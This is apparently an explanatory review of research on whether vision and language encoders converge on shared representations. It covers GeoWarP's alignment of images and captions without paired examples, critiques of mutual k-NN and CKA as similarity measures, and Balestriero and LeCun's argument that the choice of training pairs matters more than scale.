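As a control, they also shuffled COCO's pairs in the same way as Maniparambil and colleagues, but used vision networks with random weights and raw pixel values. The similarity to text still fell steadily, though from a lower starting point than for trained networks. Photographs of related things often have similar colours, as when farm animals appear against green landscapes, and random networks roughly preserve the distances between images. Some agreement with text therefore comes from the photographs themselves and requires no learning. The control measured similarity scores, so it does not show how many classes a random network could match.

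### GeoWarP aligns whole collections

Schnaus and colleagues (2026) used individual images and captions instead of class labels. They randomly split COCO's 82,783 training images in half and kept only the images from one half and only the captions from the other, so no caption described any of the images they kept. They then looked for an orthogonal map between the two sets.

Their method, GeoWarP, has three stages:

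1. Clustering: GeoWarP draws 10,000 image embeddings and 10,000 caption embeddings at random and sorts each set into 30 clusters.
2. Matching the clusters: there are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to match 30 image clusters with 30 caption clusters. A solver looks for the one that gives the cluster centres the highest CKA. GeoWarP repeats this 30 times with new samples, averages the results, and uses them to pair individual images with captions provisionally.
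3. Refinement: GeoWarP finds the orthogonal map W that minimises the sum of ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² over the provisional pairs, which has an exact solution. It applies this map to a new batch of images, pairs them one to one with captions near where they land, and fits the map again. It does this 100 times.

All the provisional pairs are strictly wrong, but they are still useful if photographs of skiers mostly go with captions about skiing. Matching clusters gives the refinement a good starting point. With DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, 7.6% of wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one before any refinement, compared with 26% to 47% for four starting methods that do not match clusters. Refinement then reduced the 7.6% to 2.0%.

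That was a favourable combination. The next table averages over all 21 combinations of seven image encoders, trained only on images, and three text encoders. The test used 40,504 new COCO images with their captions. The table also includes CLIP for comparison.

| Method | Wrong captions ahead of the right one | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 20,250 |
| vec2vec | near 50% | 20,000 |
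| mini-vec2vec | 22.3% | 9,000 |
| GeoWarP | 15.4% | 6,200 |
| CLIP | 0.06% | 24 |

GeoWarP does far better than chance without any pairs, and because its orthogonal map preserves distances, the result is direct evidence that the two spaces share them. But it ranks about 6,200 wrong captions ahead of the right one on average, so it recovers the general subject of an image rather than its caption. vec2vec may have failed partly because it had too little data, about 41,000 embeddings per side. Jha and colleagues found that it failed between text encoders when one side had only 10,000 embeddings, though 50,000 were enough when the other side had a million.

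Getting the general subject right is often enough for simple classification. GeoWarP's maps put the right class first for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images on average, against 10% by chance. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each, the right class was among the first five for 30.1% and 26.5% of images, against 5% by chance. The combination of encoders that scored 37% on CIFAR-10 with the 2025 method scored 69% with GeoWarP, even though GeoWarP had fitted its map to COCO rather than to the images it classified.

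Schnaus and colleagues also used GeoWarP to generate pictures from captions. They trained an image generator on ImageNet photographs to produce pictures from DINOv2 embeddings, then gave it caption embeddings that GeoWarP had mapped into DINOv2's space. Another model answered questions about each caption from the generated picture. It was right 59% of the time when GeoWarP used no pairs and 69% with 100 pairs, compared with 87% for real photographs and 24% for an arbitrary map. The text encoder in this test, MPNet, had been trained on COCO captions. Contriever, which had not, scored 44% without pairs, so the method can work with an encoder that wasn't trained on the captions. Other differences between the two encoders could explain the gap in their scores.

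### What the method still needs

GeoWarP needs no pairs, but in these tests it relied on text that describes photographs. When Schnaus and colleagues combined COCO images with captions from a different collection, the share of wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one rose from 15.4% to 23.6%. The method can therefore work without a hidden pairing between the two sets. But the images still showed everyday scenes, and the captions described such scenes. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text on the web describes nothing visible. A harder test would use unselected photographs and unselected text.

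How the text is embedded also matters. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to imagine the scene described in each caption, then averaged its internal vectors over the words it generated. This worked well with COCO's short captions, but no method reliably aligned the resulting embeddings on three collections with long, detailed captions.

A few known pairs help GeoWarP considerably. Schnaus and colleagues compared it with seven methods that rely on pairs, including local CKA and SOTAlign, using DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B on COCO. They measured the share of wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's share was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competitor's. With 100 pairs it was 3.2 times lower, and with 1,000 pairs a simple orthogonal map did nearly as well as GeoWarP. Some competitors matched the result GeoWarP achieved without any pairs, but they needed 100 to 500 pairs.

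Success depends strongly on how similar the geometries already are. Across combinations of encoders and collections, CKA explained 73% of the variation in GeoWarP's results, and mutual k-NN explained 40%. CKA may have explained more partly because GeoWarP matches clusters by maximising CKA. The relationship also held in other fields, such as medicine and astronomy, where six of 14 combinations scored close to chance, all with a CKA of 0.25 or less. But calculating CKA between two modalities requires matched examples, so someone without any can use GeoWarP to produce a map but has no reliable way yet to tell whether it is any good.

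## Whether the agreement is more than coarse, and what increases it

GeoWarP, which aligned images and captions without paired examples, usually recovered an image's general subject but not its caption. Koepke and colleagues argue that image and text models have little more in common than this agreement about broad categories. They don't consider it a single representation, because that would also require the models to arrange the items within each category in the same way. They replace Plato's one reality with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an Umwelt, the perceptual world of a particular species. For example, a tick senses heat and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap only partly.

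### Enlarging the pool of neighbours

Huh and colleagues looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items. In such a small pool, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues kept these 1,024 images and captions as queries but enlarged the pool, first to a million pairs from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. In a larger pool, an image model and a language model might both find good matches but choose different items. For a captioned photograph of a car, the image model might find a photograph of a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

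With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, mutual k-NN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. Agreement between models of the same modality changed much less. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59–62% of queries at every pool size, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35–45%. These pairs come from the same families, which favours agreement, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder was also far more stable than agreement between image and text models. Image–text agreement still fell when the best layers were chosen again at each pool size, and when descriptions of about 480 words replaced Wikipedia's captions.

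When the number of neighbours, k, was kept at 1% of the pool, the agreement did not fall as the pool grew. Both results follow if the models share only coarse structure. Suppose they agree perfectly on 100 equally large categories but order the items within each category independently. In a pool of 1,000, each category has ten items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are almost exactly its category, and the two models agree. In a pool of 15 million, each category has 150,000 items. An item's ten nearest neighbours are still in its category, but each model has a different ten, and the expected overlap is 10/150,000, or about 0.00007. If k rises to 150,000, the neighbours again make up almost the whole category, and the two models agree again.

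An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance. Chance is about k/n, so for a pool of 15 million the overlap is about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues' figure of about 800 is for a pool of one million. If the models shared only the 100 categories in the example, the overlap would stay at 100 times chance however large the pool became. A ratio of 12,000 suggests that they share much finer distinctions than those categories.

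Near-duplicate images weaken this reply. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool, but most of the matches they inspected in the larger pools were copies they had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently. A score of 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour means about one match among 1,024 queries. The ten-neighbour score means roughly 80 shared neighbours out of 10,240, and it is unclear how many of those are copies. Koepke and colleagues also argue that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap below 1% rules out convergence, however far above chance it is. That argument is right about full convergence, but it doesn't settle how much fine structure the models share.

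Mutual k-NN scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to the models. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated images per caption from one to twelve, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbours were often other images for the same caption, which had no match on the text side. They treat this as a flaw in the score. Their argument about larger pools therefore depends on the comparison with same-modality pairs, which shows that a larger pool does not by itself make the score collapse.

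### How close two models of one modality come

In a second experiment, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with descriptions written by Google's Gemini, ranging from one sentence to over 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2's agreement with 12 language models against the agreement between pairs of image models. Besides CKA, they used the rank correlation of distances, which measures how closely two models match in the way they order the distances between all pairs of items.

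Image–text agreement reached 83–92% of the level for image models in CKA, but only 51–58% in rank correlation. The gap between the measures arises because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the embeddings vary most. It can be rewritten as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²

where uᵢ and vⱼ describe how the items spread along each direction in the two models, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the rescaled variances along those directions. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the three largest directions held 27% and 31% of the variance but supplied 80% of the weight in CKA. Using only these three, the rank correlation was 0.75. Using all of them, it fell to 0.55, whereas for two models of one modality it fell by at most 0.02. The smaller directions therefore contain structure that models of one modality share with each other but not with the other modality.

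Image and language models also agree on how images within a single ImageNet class relate to each other, which fits the sceptics' account less well. The rank correlation for image–text pairs within classes was 77–85% of that for pairs of image models, whereas models that shared only broad categories should order the images within a class almost independently. The share is about the same for the averages of whole classes, where image–text pairs scored 0.79 and the weakest pair of image models 0.94. The shared structure therefore goes beyond class names, but the agreement within a class need not be very fine, because two photographs of the same breed of dog can still differ in obvious ways, such as whether the dog is indoors.

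On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, longer captions raised rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain beyond about 250 words. Language models given the same captions had rank correlations of 0.92–0.99 with one another, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how each modality organises the details. But they averaged each language model's vectors over all the words in a caption. If averaging loses the same details in every language model, the averaged vectors could agree across models and still lack information that the image encoder has.

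### What survives calibration

The dispute over measurement concerns whether apparent agreement comes from the size of the networks. To calibrate a score s, Gröger and colleagues find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores from shuffled pairs exceed, and convert s into

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

After correction, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, but 0.49 if the threshold is 0.02. CKA needs the larger correction because some models in Huh and colleagues' test had eight times as many dimensions as there were examples. Gröger and colleagues also prove, for a simple random model, that raw CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of examples stays fixed, even if the true similarity is low.

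They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability to predict text.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, estimator without sample-size bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

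After calibration, all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than shuffled pairs by both global and local measures, but global similarity largely stopped rising with model ability. The CKA scores of 0.66 to 0.82 that Koepke and colleagues obtained on Wikipedia images also include this calibration. These results are compatible with GeoWarP, which requires two particular models to have similar overall geometries but doesn't require larger models to be more similar than smaller ones.

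Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The evidence about distances comes from a version of CKA that counts only very close items, which showed no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. This test may be too insensitive. Its raw scores were near 1, which happens when the measure is so narrow that each item counts as similar only to itself. Shuffling the items then barely changes the table of similarities, so the test could miss real agreement about distances. Significant agreement returned when the measure included somewhat more distant items.

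Koepke and colleagues answer that the surviving "local" agreement is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the pool. With a pool of a million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about the ten nearest neighbours, but they still agreed more about the nearest 10,000. The table also supports this answer, since the trend was almost as strong with k = 100 neighbours, about a tenth of the pool.

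But the two scores probably don't just measure the same coarse overlap, since after calibration one rises with ability and the other mostly doesn't. One possible explanation is that small and large language models already share with image models the broadest layout, which dominates CKA, while better language models match image models more closely at an intermediate scale, around 1% of the pool. Neither paper tests this directly.

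### Whether stronger language models agree more

Huh and colleagues expected agreement to keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues fitted straight lines to the 19 language models from the original study, predicting each model's mutual k-NN with DINOv2 from benchmark scores, and then applied the lines to 36 newer models. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the line predicted worse than the newer models' average mutual k-NN would.

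| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued for the first two benchmarks, which are closest to what language models learn in training, but this depended on the choice of models and metric. In a separate analysis of 25 recent models without instruction tuning or similar later training, R² was negative on all six benchmarks. It was also negative on all six when calibrated CKA or rank correlation replaced mutual k-NN.

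The failure of reasoning scores to predict agreement is weaker evidence against the original hypothesis than it may seem. A model can become much better at arithmetic without learning anything new about what scenes contain, and arithmetic scores predicted agreement poorly even among the original models. The newest models tested were open-weight ones from 2025, such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so the largest current models remain untested. The experiment also did not improve the vision and language models together, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

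### Training on two descriptions of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of training pairs matters more than scale. Their theorem about separately trained encoders concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn from pairs of inputs, x and x′, by minimising

E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)

The first term draws the two embeddings together. The second prevents the encoder from giving every input the same embedding, for example by requiring the dimensions to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance.

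Suppose every state of the world z has an image and a caption, each of which identifies z. The outputs of the image encoder and the text encoder are then both functions of z. If the image training data pairs any two states as often as the text training data does, the two encoders are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, their embeddings must agree up to a rotation.

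The proof assumes a finite world and perfect training. Uniqueness follows for the objective above when a gap separates the directions the encoder keeps from those it discards. Balestriero and LeCun have not proved uniqueness for the objective they use in their experiments. Real captions also omit much of what a photograph contains, so they don't identify a single state.

An extension of the theorem allows each scene to have many captions with different wording. Two captions of one scene have only the scene in common, so an encoder trained to match them isn't rewarded for recording the wording. Two masked copies of one caption also share its wording, so an encoder trained to match them may use some of its dimensions to record it. No rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image. In a test on photographs with five captions each, the scene explained about 80% of the embedding,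 by the paper's measure, for an encoder trained on different captions. It explained 66% for one trained on masked copies and 61% for one trained on next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models.

Next-token prediction falls short of the theorem's assumptions in two ways. First, it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, and the two share an author's style as well as a subject. Second, its best solutions can differ by more than a rotation. The loss depends only on dot products between the vector h for the preceding text and a vector w for each possible next token. Replacing h with Gh and every w with G⁻ᵀw, for any invertible matrix G, leaves these products unchanged. Since G can stretch the space, two perfectly trained language models could still have different distances between their text vectors. Balestriero and LeCun treat poor alignment between language models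 and images as a prediction to test, which this argument doesn't prove.

### A small text encoder that beats large language models

Their largest experiment trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on texts attached to 940 million web images. One encoder learned to match different texts about the same image. Two others used the same texts, but one learned from masked copies and the other by next-token prediction. The table gives each encoder's mutual k-NN with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, and how often GeoWarP, using no pairs, put the right ImageNet-100 class among its top five choices.

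| Text encoder | Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | ImageNet-100, no pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts about one image, 109M | 0.184 | 64.4% |
| Next-token prediction, 109M | 0.111 | 20.3% |
| Masked copies of one text, 109M | 0.088 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | not tested | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 | 68.7% |

The small encoder scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters. Its score of 0.184 is the average of three training runs. A fourth run, with one setting doubled, scored only 0.121, but the average of all four, 0.168, is still higher than Qwen2.5-72B's score.

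The encoder was trained without images, but some of its training text depended on image–text training. Each web image came with its original alt-text and two captions written by a model that uses CLIP's image encoder. Balestriero and LeCun tested the effect of these captions on a smaller encoder with 33 million parameters. It scored 0.107 with all three texts, but 0.060 when a text-only language model's paraphrase of the alt-text replaced the two captions. Training on masked copies of the alt-text alone gave 0.055. Without the captioner, learning from two texts brought only a small gain, and the original encoder's lead over large language models depends on text that carries information from CLIP.

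The three 109M encoders used identical captions, so the captions alone cannot explain the differences among them. However, the most successful encoder also used information about which captions belonged to the same image, which ordinary text rarely contains. Supplying that information is not enough. In a smaller experiment, giving a next-token model two captions of the same photograph in sequence raised its agreement with DINOv2 only from 0.122 to 0.132, while an encoder trained to match the captions reached 0.232.

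Using more images still helped when the training pairs were suitable. With the amount of training held constant, increasing the number of images from 0.4 million to 51 million raised the Wikipedia score from 0.090 to 0.115 for encoders that matched different texts. For encoders trained on masked copies, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057.

The score of 0.184 comes from the same 1,024-item test that Koepke and colleagues consider too coarse, so their objection still applies. The encoder also led on 5,000 COCO pairs, with 0.161 against 0.108 for Qwen2.5-72B, but Balestriero and LeCun did not test it on a pool of millions.

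Their best evidence of finer agreement comes from matching images to individual captions without using known pairs. They ran GeoWarP on about 15,000 Flickr photographs and the captions of 15,000 others, then used the resulting map to search 1,000 new captions. It ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of images on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between runs. Chance would give 0.1%, and the other text encoders they tried, including CLIP's, reached at most 0.3%. An orthogonal map found without pairs can therefore sometimes identify a particular caption, at least when the text encoder was trained on captions that another model generated from images.
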